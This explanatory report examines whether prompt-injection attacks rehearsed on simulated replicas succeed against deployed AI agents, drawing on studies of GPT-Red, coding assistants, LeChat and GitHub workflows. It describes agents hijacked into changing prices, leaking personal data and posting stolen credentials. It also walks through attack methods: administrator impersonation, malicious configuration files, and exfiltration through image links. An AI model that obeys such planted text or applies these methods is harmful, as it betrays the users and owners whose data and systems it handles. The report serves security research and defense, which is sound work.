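# How well attacks practiced on simulated replicas transfer to deployed AI agents

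## Agents, replicas and what counts as transfer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on someone's behalf, for example by reading a mailbox, booking a hotel, editing a file or paying a bill. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it can try to misdirect the agent, but finding wording that works usually takes some experimenting. An attacker who cannot experiment freely on the live agent can practice on a replica, which is any stand-in for it, such as a simulation of the deployment or another model. Red-teamers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, also practice on replicas. The value of this practice depends on transfer, the extent to which attacks that work on the replica also work on the deployed agent.

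### What an agent consists of

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body that studies the security of AI systems. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools. The model itself only takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. To open an email, for example, it writes a request in an agreed format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

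That surrounding software is the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists its essentials as the loop just described, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The coding product Claude Code is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors keep the word "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before the agent runs. The broad sense of "harness" covers everything around the model, including instructions, tools, permissions, filters and memory, and is the useful one for studying attacks.

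Permissions determine which of an agent's actions are carried out. For example, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas asks the user to confirm certain consequential steps, such as making a purchase or sending an email. If the model tries to send an email, it isn't sent until the user agrees.

The harness can matter as much to security as the model does. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models inside six open-source harnesses for web browsing and attacked every combination. They measured how often the agent avoided the unsafe action on tasks it was able to carry out. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the rate was 83.79% in Agent-E and 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. The ranking of models also changed with the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average across harnesses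 but did worse than GPT-4o in Agent-E. An attacker who knows only which model a company uses therefore lacks some of the information needed to build a good replica.

### Prompt injection

A model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one combined input. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text or an image, called the payload, that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the problem to the lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, an old weakness in computer security.

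In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types a message meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the payload is in third-party content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction when describing an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find both kinds.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. One message, a newsletter from a garden center, includes a request that any AI reading it finish with a kind word about tulips. If the summary ends by praising tulips, an indirect injection has worked. The user did not ask for the praise and may not notice it. OpenAI gives a hypothetical case with the same mechanism, in which the planted request is to forward tax documents to a stranger.

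The newsletter's author cannot see the summary. Indirect attackers often lack query access, which is the ability to try inputs on the target and see what it does. This is a large part of the reason to build a replica.

### How a replica can differ from the deployment

The most obvious difference is the model. An attacker who does not know which model the target runs, or cannot access its internals, may use a different one, called a surrogate model.

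A replica can also run the right model in the wrong harness, and even small differences between harnesses can change how often an attack succeeds. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the model and tasks fixed and moved only the block of text describing the tools, from the standing instructions at the top of the input to a place after the newest tool result. On simulated banking tasks, this reduced the share of episodes in which the agent complied with the injection from 48% to 29%. An attacker would have little reason to expect the position of that text to matter.

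A replica's tools and data may be imitations. AgentDojo, a widely used test framework from ETH Zurich, offers four simulated settings (office work, travel, the chat service Slack, and banking) in which no real money or mail moves. In the public attack competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model made up some of the tool results and the organizers prepared others in advance. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally stand in front of their models, and showed attackers the whole preceding conversation, which outsiders would rarely see.

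Finally, the replica may be out of date. OpenAI reported that after its automated attacker found a new class of injections against Atlas, it trained a new version of the browser agent and released it to all users. Even an accurate replica made a week earlier would no longer have matched the deployed agent.

The simulation gap is the set of differences between a replica and the real deployment that change an attack's outcome. These differences can make the replica easier or harder to attack. A replica can also give an attacker more information than the real deployment would. OpenAI's attacker, for example, practiced on a simulator that returned the target's full reasoning, which the company does not show to outside users.

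### Payload transfer and skill transfer

Payload transfer means that a fixed attack found on one system works on another. Wallace and colleagues tested for it by training an early attacker against nine models and running the attacks it found for one model on the other eight. Many did not work on the other models, apparently because the attacker had tailored each attack to its target's weaknesses.

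Skill transfer means that an attacker trained on some systems finds new attacks on others. The fully trained GPT-Red did this in ten data-theft scenarios held out of its training, attacking a coding agent through an unfamiliar harness. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same setup did about as well on the easy scenarios but stopped making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

Transfer of a payload and transfer of an attacker's skill call for different defenses. A developer who trains a model against a known payload may stop that payload everywhere, but a skilled attacker will write another. To do so, the attacker usually needs a target or a copy of it to practice on. GPT-Red, for example, tries its drafts on one or the other and revises them. The two kinds of transfer can also occur in sequence. GPT-Red practiced on a simulated vending-machine agent that it had not trained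 on, then used what it had found on the live agent.

### Three rates

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Papers differ in what they count as a success and which attempts they include, so their rates can't be meaningfully compared without checking how each was calculated. Dziemian and colleagues divided by all attempts and, in most scenarios, counted an attempt as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Wallace and colleagues in one experiment counted a scenario as successfully attacked if any of several attempts worked, and in another averaged over attempts. Wu and colleagues excluded from the denominator every task that the agent could not do even without an attack. In the banking test by Jia and colleagues, the success rate for the same runs was 48% when any harmful step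 containing the attacker's details counted, and 34% when the agent had to achieve the attacker's goal in full.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks with one attempt at each, and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had the same 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the average to nearly 100%. The lower result means that some tasks kept failing over repeated attempts.

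The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on a source system that also succeed on a target system. Dziemian and colleagues report a slightly different "transfer ASR", which pools attacks from all sources, including those first found on the target itself. Their breakdown by pairs of models gives the transfer rate as defined here.

The rerun rate is the share of successful attacks that succeed again on the same system. It is below 100% because a language model normally picks each next word with some randomness, so an identical input can lead to different actions. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully remove this variation. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that an agent at this setting still took a different number of steps on a repeat of the same scenario.

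A transfer rate means little without the rerun rate. Suppose a replica is identical to the deployment and each payload works half the time, so the rerun rate is 50%. If an attacker keeps the payloads that succeed once on the replica and runs them on the live agent, about half will fail. The transfer rate is then about 50%, even though the simulation gap is zero. If the rerun rate were 95%, a transfer rate of 50% would point to a real gap.

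The size of the effect follows from how success is spread over the cases. Let p be the chance that a given attack works on a given task, m the average of p over all cases, and V the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between cases, as opposed to chance within a case:

V = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

An attack enters the stock of successes with probability p and then succeeds again with probability p, so

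rerun rate = E[p²] / E[p] = m + V(1 − m)

If every case either always works or never does, V and the rerun rate are both 1. If all cases have the same chance of working, V is 0, and a case that worked before is no more likely than average to work again.

Jia and colleagues measured V by replaying AgentDojo episodes exactly up to the step where the agent reads the injection, then letting the agent continue from there eight times without written-out reasoning and four times with it. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, at average success rates of 42% and 32%. By the formula above, those figures imply rerun rates of about 95% and 74%. A transfer rate in the low seventies would therefore not be evidence of a gap for the version with reasoning.

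Across the reasoning agents tested, two runs of the same case disagreed up to 35% of the time. On three of the four AgentDojo settings, Qwen3-8B needed 3 to 11 runs per task for the majority verdict to have a 90% chance of being right. Averages over a whole benchmark moved by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between runs. The verdict from one run on a single payload is therefore unreliable, and transfer studies begin by selecting single payloads. In the competition data, most attacks had only one judged run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, many failed, though rerun success rates were still 50% or more for the Claude and GPT families.

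### From obedience to live success

A payload that works on a replica still has to get through three stages in the deployment:

live success = chance the text reaches the agent × chance the agent obeys it × chance the action takes effect

Each chance is conditional on the attack succeeding at the stage before, so the three can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent. But all three must describe the same set of attacks, so multiplying a delivery rate from one study by an obedience rate from another gives a rough guess at best.

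Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. On the replica, the attacker pastes the payload into the agent's input, the agent obeys six times in ten, and the simulated tools do whatever the agent requests, so the attack succeeds 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 60% of the time. In the deployment, a mail filter removes half the messages, the agent works under slightly different instructions and obeys four times in ten, and permission rules or alert users block seven in ten of the resulting actions, so the attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. The live success rate is a tenth of the replica's, a much larger drop than the fall in obedience from 60% to 40%.

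Real measurements also show that an attack can fail because the agent never reads the payload. Rashidi planted payloads in the results of successive tool calls by an agent running GPT-4o-mini, over 20 scenarios, and separated the cases in which the agent read the payload and ignored it from those in which it finished before reaching it. Moving the payload from the first tool result to the second cut the success rate from 60% to 20%. Nearly all of this apparent robustness arose because the agent finished before reaching the payload, which it read in 18 scenarios in the first position but only 7 in the second. When the agent did read the payload, it obeyed in 12 of 18 runs in the first position and 4 of 7 in the second, and these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

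An agent may follow an injected instruction without completing the attacker's goal. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web agents, found that simple injections partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. They fully achieved the attacker's goal in only 17%, according to the summary in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence", which is weak protection because a more competent agent would complete the attack.

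Incompetence also distorts measurements of obedience. An agent may seem to resist an instruction only because following it takes too much work, so *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) varies the effort required, from an action on the current page to one several pages away. Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless task needing the same clicks, and counted a failed attack as a defense only if the agent could do the harmless task. An agent may also seem to obey an injected instruction when it would have acted unsafely without one, for example by filling in any credit-card field it encounters. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one harness, SeeAct, took the unsafe action 50.00% of the time when the page contained no injected instruction and 49.37% of the time when it did.

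The available kinds of evidence differ in which of the three factors they can isolate:

| Kind of evidence | Text reaches the agent | Agent obeys | Action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rehearsed on a copy, then run on the live agent | Only as part of the total, unless logs separate it | Same | Same |
| Same attacks in simulated and real environments | Yes, if delivery is realistic | Yes | Yes, if real tools and permissions are in place |
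| Same attacks on one model in different harnesses | Yes, where the harness filters what the model reads | Yes, for model and harness together | Partly, since the web pages are usually test pages |
| Payloads moved from one model to another | No, the tester inserts the text | Yes | Usually no |
| Payloads computed on open surrogate models | Usually no | Yes | Usually no |
| Old payloads replayed against updated models | Usually no | Yes, as a change over time | Only if the replay runs through the full product |

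## Attacks rehearsed on a copy and then run on the live agent

The most direct way to measure transfer is to develop an attack on a copy of an agent and then run it on the agent itself. Few researchers have published such a test. In 2026 OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, practiced on a simulated vending-machine agent and then got the real one to change prices and cancel an order. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested coding assistants in many more trials. The average success rate fell from 87% on the copies to 50% on the real assistants.

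### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red to measure and improve its other models' resistance to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it further by self-play. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), two sides improve by competing with each other.

In each round, a defender model carried out a task, such as searching the web or editing code, while GPT-Red pursued an attack goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red could alter one piece of untrusted material, such as a search result or the body of an email. It tested drafts on the defender, then submitted a final version and earned a reward if that version achieved the goal within the rules. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved,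 old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

To keep the attacks realistic, automatic checks rejected any that altered something a real outsider could not reach. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, because in early runs an attacker facing a single defender often settled on one narrow kind of attack. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

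OpenAI first compared GPT-Red with people on its own replica of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the replica's scenarios, against 13% for human attackers, helped by its ability to query the target. They acknowledge that the replica had no safeguards outside the model, which inflates success rates compared with those of real attackers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, GPT-Red does poorly at attacks that take place over a long exchange and at hiding instructions in images.

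### The vending machine test

Andon Labs built Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks with customers on Slack, tracks stock, changes prices, and orders products based on its budget and customer demand. OpenAI compares it to Project Vend, an earlier agent of the same kind. Under the instructions Anthropic published for such an agent, the agent runs a business with a cash balance, and people from Andon Labs do physical jobs like restocking.

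Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and access to a simulated version. GPT-Red could send messages to the simulated agent and see which tools it called in response. OpenAI's announcement describes the simulation as one that "closely mirrors" the real deployment. GPT-Red had three objectives:

- cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed;
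- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation, then ran its attack on the production agent while posing as a trusted administrator. It met all three objectives.

In the test, the message reached the agent, the agent followed its instructions, and the resulting actions took effect in a working shop. The message was easy to deliver because reading messages from customers is part of Vendy's job. No confirmation step stopped the price changes, whereas the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas asks its user before making a purchase.

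### How much three successes can show

Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which three successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29

The interval therefore runs from 29% to 100%. That is too narrow, because the calculation assumes three independent trials, but all three objectives involved the same agent, and Wallace and colleagues describe a single attack used for all of them. An agent that accepts a false administrator for one request will probably accept the same administrator for the next. If the test counts as one trial, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Both intervals describe repeated attempts on Vendy, which is a sample of only one system for vending agents or AI agents in general.

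The test also gives no transfer rate, because Wallace and colleagues do not report how many attacks worked in the simulation or how many of those they tried on the live agent. They mention no attack that worked on the simulated Vendy but failed on the real one. That could mean there were none, or that the paper describes only the attempt that worked.

The paper also describes no control attempts on Vendy, either by an attacker without the simulation or by an ordinary GPT-5.5 with it. Impersonating an administrator is an old trick, and a first draft of the attack might have worked on the live agent too. The test therefore shows that a rehearsed attack can succeed on a real system, but not how much the rehearsal contributed.

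GPT-Red had an important advantage because it was given a close simulation of the agent and could see the agent's tool calls. Wallace and colleagues present the experiment as an attack with incomplete knowledge of the target's model and harness, and GPT-Red could not read everything about them. But a close simulation behaves according to many details that its user never sees, and an attacker can adapt to those details by trial and error. An outsider would have to build the copy first, and because of errors in it, some attacks that worked on the copy would probably fail on the live agent.

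Few outsiders have an attacker like GPT-Red, either. OpenAI has kept the model internal, and Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the paper's lead authors, said that training one is not something "that someone could easily do", as The Next Web reports.

### The Codex test

In its second case study, OpenAI set GPT-Red against Codex CLI, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) mentions the targets of both case studies together, as autonomous agents that GPT-Red had broken, but the two tests measured different things. In the Codex test, GPT-Red worked on the target agent itself, with no separate copy to practice on, and learned from the results, so the experiment measures skill transfer.

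In ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red kept finding attacks after an ordinary GPT-5.5 had stalled. The target agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model. Each attacker could choose which scenario to try next and use what it had learned in the others. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times from a fresh start and tracked the number of successful injections against the amount of text the attacker had generated.

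This experiment has the baseline that the vending machine test lacks, and it shows that training improved the attacker on unfamiliar tasks. But it cannot show whether an attack perfected on a copy of Codex would have worked on a programmer's installation, with its own files, permissions and settings.

### Five coding assistants and their copies

Xie and colleagues report numbers, which the vending machine test does not. They built simulated versions of five coding assistants (Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf) from the products' leaked internal instructions and tool definitions. All five simulations ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. The real products run inside graphical programs, which makes large automated experiments on them difficult.

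The attacks were meant to make the assistant run a harmful command regardless of what the user had asked for. Xie and colleagues paired each of ten commands with ten user requests, for 100 cases per assistant. In every case a malicious add-on was already connected to the assistant, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be to get one installed. They tested hand-written attacks adapted from an earlier paper and attacks that an automated search had refined on the copies.

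| Assistant | Refined attack, copy | Refined attack, product | Hand-written attack, copy | Hand-written attack, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 92% | 63% | 38% | 3% |
| Copilot | 85% | 41% | 78% | 1% |
| Trae | 89% | 72% | 78% | 3% |
| Cline and Windsurf, average | 84% | 38% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| All five, average | 87% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The 38% for Cline and Windsurf follows from the overall average and the other three results.

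The paper gives success rates of 86.8% on the copies and 50.4% on the products, but does not match them case by case. If the product tests used the same 100 cases per assistant, between 43% and 58% of the refined attacks that worked on a copy also worked on the product. The rate is 58% (50.4 / 86.8) if every attack that succeeded on a product also succeeded on the copy. It is 43% if the two sets of successes overlap as little as possible, because the two success rates add up to 137.2%, so at least 37.2% of cases must have succeeded on both (37.2 / 86.8).

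Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the vendors' own defenses and to differences between simulation and reality, without separating the two. The design of the copies may explain part of it, because no tool ran on them and the researchers judged only the assistant's first response. A product can also use permission rules or a warning to the user to stop a command after the model requests it. Tests on the copies therefore measured only whether the model obeyed, while the product tests also measured whether the command took effect. If a product ran on a different model from its copy, that would be another difference.

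The success rate of the hand-written attacks fell much more steeply, from 50% on the copies to 2% on the live agents, and this drop is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues note that their test confined these attacks to a weaker channel than the one they were designed for, but the same restriction applied on the copies, so it can't account for the drop. Some of the same researchers had published these attacks earlier, and vendors may have since hardened their products against them, though the paper does not test this.

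Whatever the cause, no single correction factor converts a success rate on these copies into one on the products. The copies ranked the two kinds of attack correctly on average, but the refined attacks succeeded less than twice as often as the others on the copies and about 25 times as often on the products. For Copilot, the two kinds succeeded 85% and 78% of the time on the copy, but 41% and 1% on the product.

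### Imprompter and AgentVigil

An earlier experiment used a simpler kind of copy. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked two commercial chat assistants, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. Both companies had released open-weight models from the same families, which anyone could download and run. The researchers computed their attacks on the downloaded models and then tried them on the commercial services. The attack made LeChat pick personal details out of a user's conversation and send them to a server the researchers controlled.

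Fu and colleagues give a success rate of nearly 80% for LeChat. In their more detailed account, they report that the attack triggered the intended tool every time and extracted personal information with 80% precision, which normally means that 80% of the extracted items were correct. The success rate therefore does not mean that the attack failed completely one time in five.

The practice model was also very close to the target. Fu and colleagues regarded the open models as versions of the ones behind the two services, so the replica mainly lacked the commercial harness. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on products whose models have no open version. By contrast, the more recent *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that injections optimized on smaller open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

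*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) also includes a "real-world" test of its automated attacker, but the test moved attacks from one replica to a somewhat more realistic one, rather than to a commercial product. The researchers developed the attacks on a benchmark of web tasks and then placed them in customer reviews on a shopping site. For ethical reasons, the site was a local copy, running open-source software that many real shops use. The agent was the standard one from WebArena, a research framework for testing web agents. The attacks led the agent to web addresses the researchers had chosen, but the paper reports no success rate.

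Attacks refined on a stand-in model can do worse against the target model than attacks written by hand. In AgentDojo's simulated offices and bank accounts, Wang and colleagues developed attacks against OpenAI's o3-mini, took the best five, and counted a task as broken if any of them worked. On tasks held back from development, these attacks broke 65% when the agent ran on o3-mini, compared with 34% for the benchmark's own hand-written attacks. They did worse than the hand-written attacks when the agent ran on GPT-4o (19% against 25%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% against 8%).

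### Commercial vision services

Image recognition researchers had studied the same problem for years before AI agents were in wide use, using adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Mao, Fu and colleagues argued in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) that earlier work had tested transfer mostly between small laboratory models, so they tested it on four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud.

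They trained their own classifiers as surrogates and altered 200 photographs in 180 ways, varying the surrogate, its training and the attack method. This produced 36,000 images for object recognition and another 36,000 for gender classification. The researchers used no information from the services while making the images.

On objects, Aliyun got about 6% of images wrong on average, AWS 7%, Baidu 19% and Google 23%. These averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, and the best settings fooled the services more often. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, because they had to match each service's labels to their own ten categories by hand and chose different confidence thresholds for different services. On gender, they tested three services and found averages between 3% and 12%. All these figures are percentages of all images sent, so they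 are attack success rates, not transfer rates.

Mao and colleagues also checked six conclusions from laboratory studies against the commercial services. One held, two held in part and three failed. For example, earlier work had recommended simple surrogates, but on the real services a surrogate of moderate depth could do better than both simpler and deeper ones. No type of surrogate was consistently best, although a laboratory study had favored one family. Advice on choosing a replica had come from experiments on other replicas, and much of it did not carry over to the real services. Image classifiers have no tools or permissions, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI agents.

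### Attacks developed on the product itself

An attacker with access to the product does not need a copy. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a joint test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection, and the whole chain succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

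The 50% is the success rate of attacks run directly on the live agent, so it doesn't measure transfer. Two of the weaknesses it reflects were in the software around the model, so a copy of the model alone could not have revealed them. A replica with simulated tools would also have lacked them unless its builder had reproduced the same faults.

Practicing on the live product can expose an attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons. It had prototypes, could have some safeguards switched off, and did not face the usual account bans. By the end of the testing, finding an attack that got past all the filters triggered many warnings. OpenAI concludes that it would probably notice an ordinary attacker doing the same and eventually ban the account. The tests covered users asking for forbidden information,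 not payloads planted in material an agent reads, but they illustrate why an attacker might prefer a private copy, where failed attempts alert nobody.

### Which attacks vendors have fixed

| Test | Where the attack was developed | Where it was run | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine (Wallace and colleagues) | Close simulation | Live agent | New safeguards in testing in July 2026 |
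| Codex (Wallace and colleagues) | The agent under test | The same agent | None specific to the agent |
| Coding assistants (Xie and colleagues) | Copies built from leaked instructions | Five products | None |
| AgentVigil (Wang and colleagues) | Benchmark | Local copy of a shop | No commercial product involved |
| Imprompter (Fu and colleagues) | Open versions of the models | LeChat and ChatGLM | LeChat patched |
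| Vision services (Mao and colleagues) | The researchers' own classifiers | Four services | None |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI and CAISI) | Released product, after early access | The same product | Fixed within one business day |

Mistral fixed LeChat by changing the harness. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, noted that Mistral had restricted the images its chat window would display, because the attack had sent data out through them. Such a change blocks the theft even if the model still obeys the payload. Someone practicing on the downloaded model alone would still see the attack succeed after it had stopped working on LeChat.

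OpenAI also included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6 so that the model itself would be more likely to ignore them.

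## Simulated environments compared with real ones

Simulated environments overstate how well some attacks would work against a deployed agent and understate how well others would. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by running the same test cases in simulators and on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 8 of 12 cases where an attack worked in the AgentDojo simulator, it failed on GitHub. In 10 of 14 cases where an attack worked on GitHub, it had failed in AgentDojo.

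### Two parts of the simulation gap

Researchers who train software agents to defend computer networks face a similar problem. A half-trained agent would do damage on a working network, so they train it in a simulator and hope that its skills carry over. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists and divided the gap between simulator and reality into two parts:

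- The virtualization gap is the difference between the simulated system and the real one, including its machines, its ordinary users and its attackers.
- The modeling gap comes from turning that system into a task for the agent. The designer decides what the agent can observe, which actions it can take, how events divide into steps and what earns a reward.

Even a perfect copy of a network would still have a modeling gap. The distinction between virtualization and modeling gaps also applies to replicas of AI agents. Xie and colleagues' copies of coding assistants lacked working tools, which was a virtualization gap, and the study judged only the first response, which was a modeling gap.

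Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured the effect of leaving routine employee activity out of a simulator. They trained defense agents in simulation and then ran them on a network of 37 virtual machines, which an automated attacker tried to take over for two hours at a time. In some runs, programs imitated employees by sending emails and opening files. This activity set off false alarms, and the agents responded by shutting down or isolating machines that were not under attack.

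When the attacker took the most direct route, the imitation employees raised the combined cost of attack and defense by 109% for an agent trained without false alarms. For an agent trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alarms, the cost rose by 80%, to less than half the first agent's cost. Doing nothing would have cost about half as much as using even the second agent, because the scenario assigned a high cost to shutting machines down. The test network was virtual, so a company's real network might cause further errors.

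In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) studied the modeling gap by training an automated network attacker in one simulator and moving it to others without retraining. The simulators posed similar tasks but described machines and actions in different formats, so they wrote fixed rules to translate between them. With these rules, the attacker won 99.1% of episodes in its original simulator and 47.4% in a similar one. In a simulator whose format differed more, it did almost nothing and won none of 20 episodes. When the researchers added a learned translation step, it won all 20.

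These results come only from simulators, although the paper's subtitle refers to transfer to real systems. Saika and colleagues also used an emulator closer to a real network, but there they compared only the mix of actions that different attackers chose, and they left full tests to future work. The attackers received their input as lists of numbers. A language model reading text would probably handle a change of format better, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well prompt injection transfers.

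### Why many attacks on GitHub workflows fail

Developers can attach workflows to code they keep on GitHub. Workflows are scripts that run automatically, for example when someone proposes a change, and some call an AI agent to review the proposal. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent for this purpose, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. Anyone who proposes a change controls text that the agent may read, and the agent may hold credentials for the project's code repository.

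GitInject's developers argue that most published attacks on such workflows would not work in practice. An attack has to clear four hurdles, and a simulation or a reading of the workflow file can overlook any of them. The hurdles fit the three factors of live success:

| Hurdle | Factor | Example from GitInject's live tests |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can start the workflow | Text reaches the agent | An attack worked in five of five runs from the owner's account, but GitHub did not run the workflow for an outsider |
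| The workflow shows the attacker's text to the agent | Text reaches the agent | OpenAI's workflow copied the proposal's description into the agent's input |
| The model follows the instruction | Agent obeys | Six of nine models refused every instruction to steal data or approve bad code that arrived in a description or bug report |
| Permissions and network rules let the harm through | Action takes effect | The agent's protected workspace hid one credential, and network rules blocked data from leaving for an outside server |

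Even an attack that clears all four may do less harm than its discoverers suggest. GitHub's default access token for a workflow expires quickly and covers a single repository. One published attack reached an organization's private repositories only because the owner had given the agent a much broader credential. GitInject reports that OpenAI also quickly detects and blocks leaked keys to its models.

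The developers do not report how many published attacks failed when they tried them, so "most" is a judgment. They cite a study that found hundreds of suspected vulnerabilities by analyzing workflow files. They doubt that many of these could be exploited in a live test, but they did not test them all. In their own experiments, 15 of 23 combinations of attack and workflow succeeded with at least one model.

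The two findings are compatible because the experiments by Isbarov and colleagues assume that the attacker can already trigger the agent, using workflows that run for any outsider without a maintainer's approval. The developers say that owners have to turn this on and that almost none do. The tens of thousands of workflow files therefore show how common the agents are, but not how many of them an outsider could reach.

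The developers also argue that simulations miss attacks that depend on how real software works. In a 2023 example, an injection made a chat assistant display an image whose web address contained private text from the conversation. The user's chat program fetched the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker. A simulation that stops at the model's reply would record only a strange link.

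GitInject's developers conclude from these cases that benchmark percentages reveal little about the security of a particular system, though they accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. They want researchers to publish reproducible reports that specify the model, harness, versions and who can trigger the agent, and that include failed attempts. They have a stake in this conclusion because they built GitInject to produce such reports.

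### GitInject's tests on real repositories

For each test, GitInject creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow and submits an attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. GitInject checks the result and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues owned all the repositories and paid for the models, so nobody else's project was at risk.

The researchers tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a maker of coding tools. Some attacks aimed to steal credentials and others to make the agent approve bad code. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The researchers ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times, and on GitHub all five runs of each combination gave the same result. An attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate of up to 43% per run, but such uniform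 results across dozens of combinations imply that a rerun would usually give the same result.

One credential theft illustrates the developers' point about real implementation details. A standard setup step had saved the repository's access token in a file that the agent could read. The protected workspace and the network rules had blocked simpler attempts. The successful attack made the agent post the token as a comment in the same repository, which the rules allowed.

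One setting controls whether the setup step saves the token. When Isbarov and colleagues turned saving off, three of nine attacks stopped working, and the agents still completed all five legitimate tasks. Testing on a replica with the wrong setting would give the wrong result for those three attacks, however well the replica reproduced the model.

The most serious attacks used configuration files, in which a project's owners leave standing instructions for coding agents. The workflows loaded the version of the file that came with the outsider's proposal, so the agent treated the outsider's text as the owners' instructions. Seven of the nine models followed malicious instructions placed there, although most of the seven had refused the same instructions in the proposal's description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them in both places.

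Wording mattered much less than placement. A smaller test with one model used ten paraphrases of each of two attacks. Every paraphrase worked when placed in the configuration file and failed when placed in the description. A replica therefore has to reproduce where the text appears and how much authority the harness gives it, since both affect whether the model follows the text.

The platform can also change the result. Isbarov and colleagues moved two attacks on Anthropic's coding agent from GitHub to GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows they wrote themselves. Both attacks worked in every run on all three platforms when placed in the configuration file. When placed in the proposal's description, the token theft failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab but worked in all five on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face workflow did not separate outsiders' text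 from the owner's instructions, but they did not check this.

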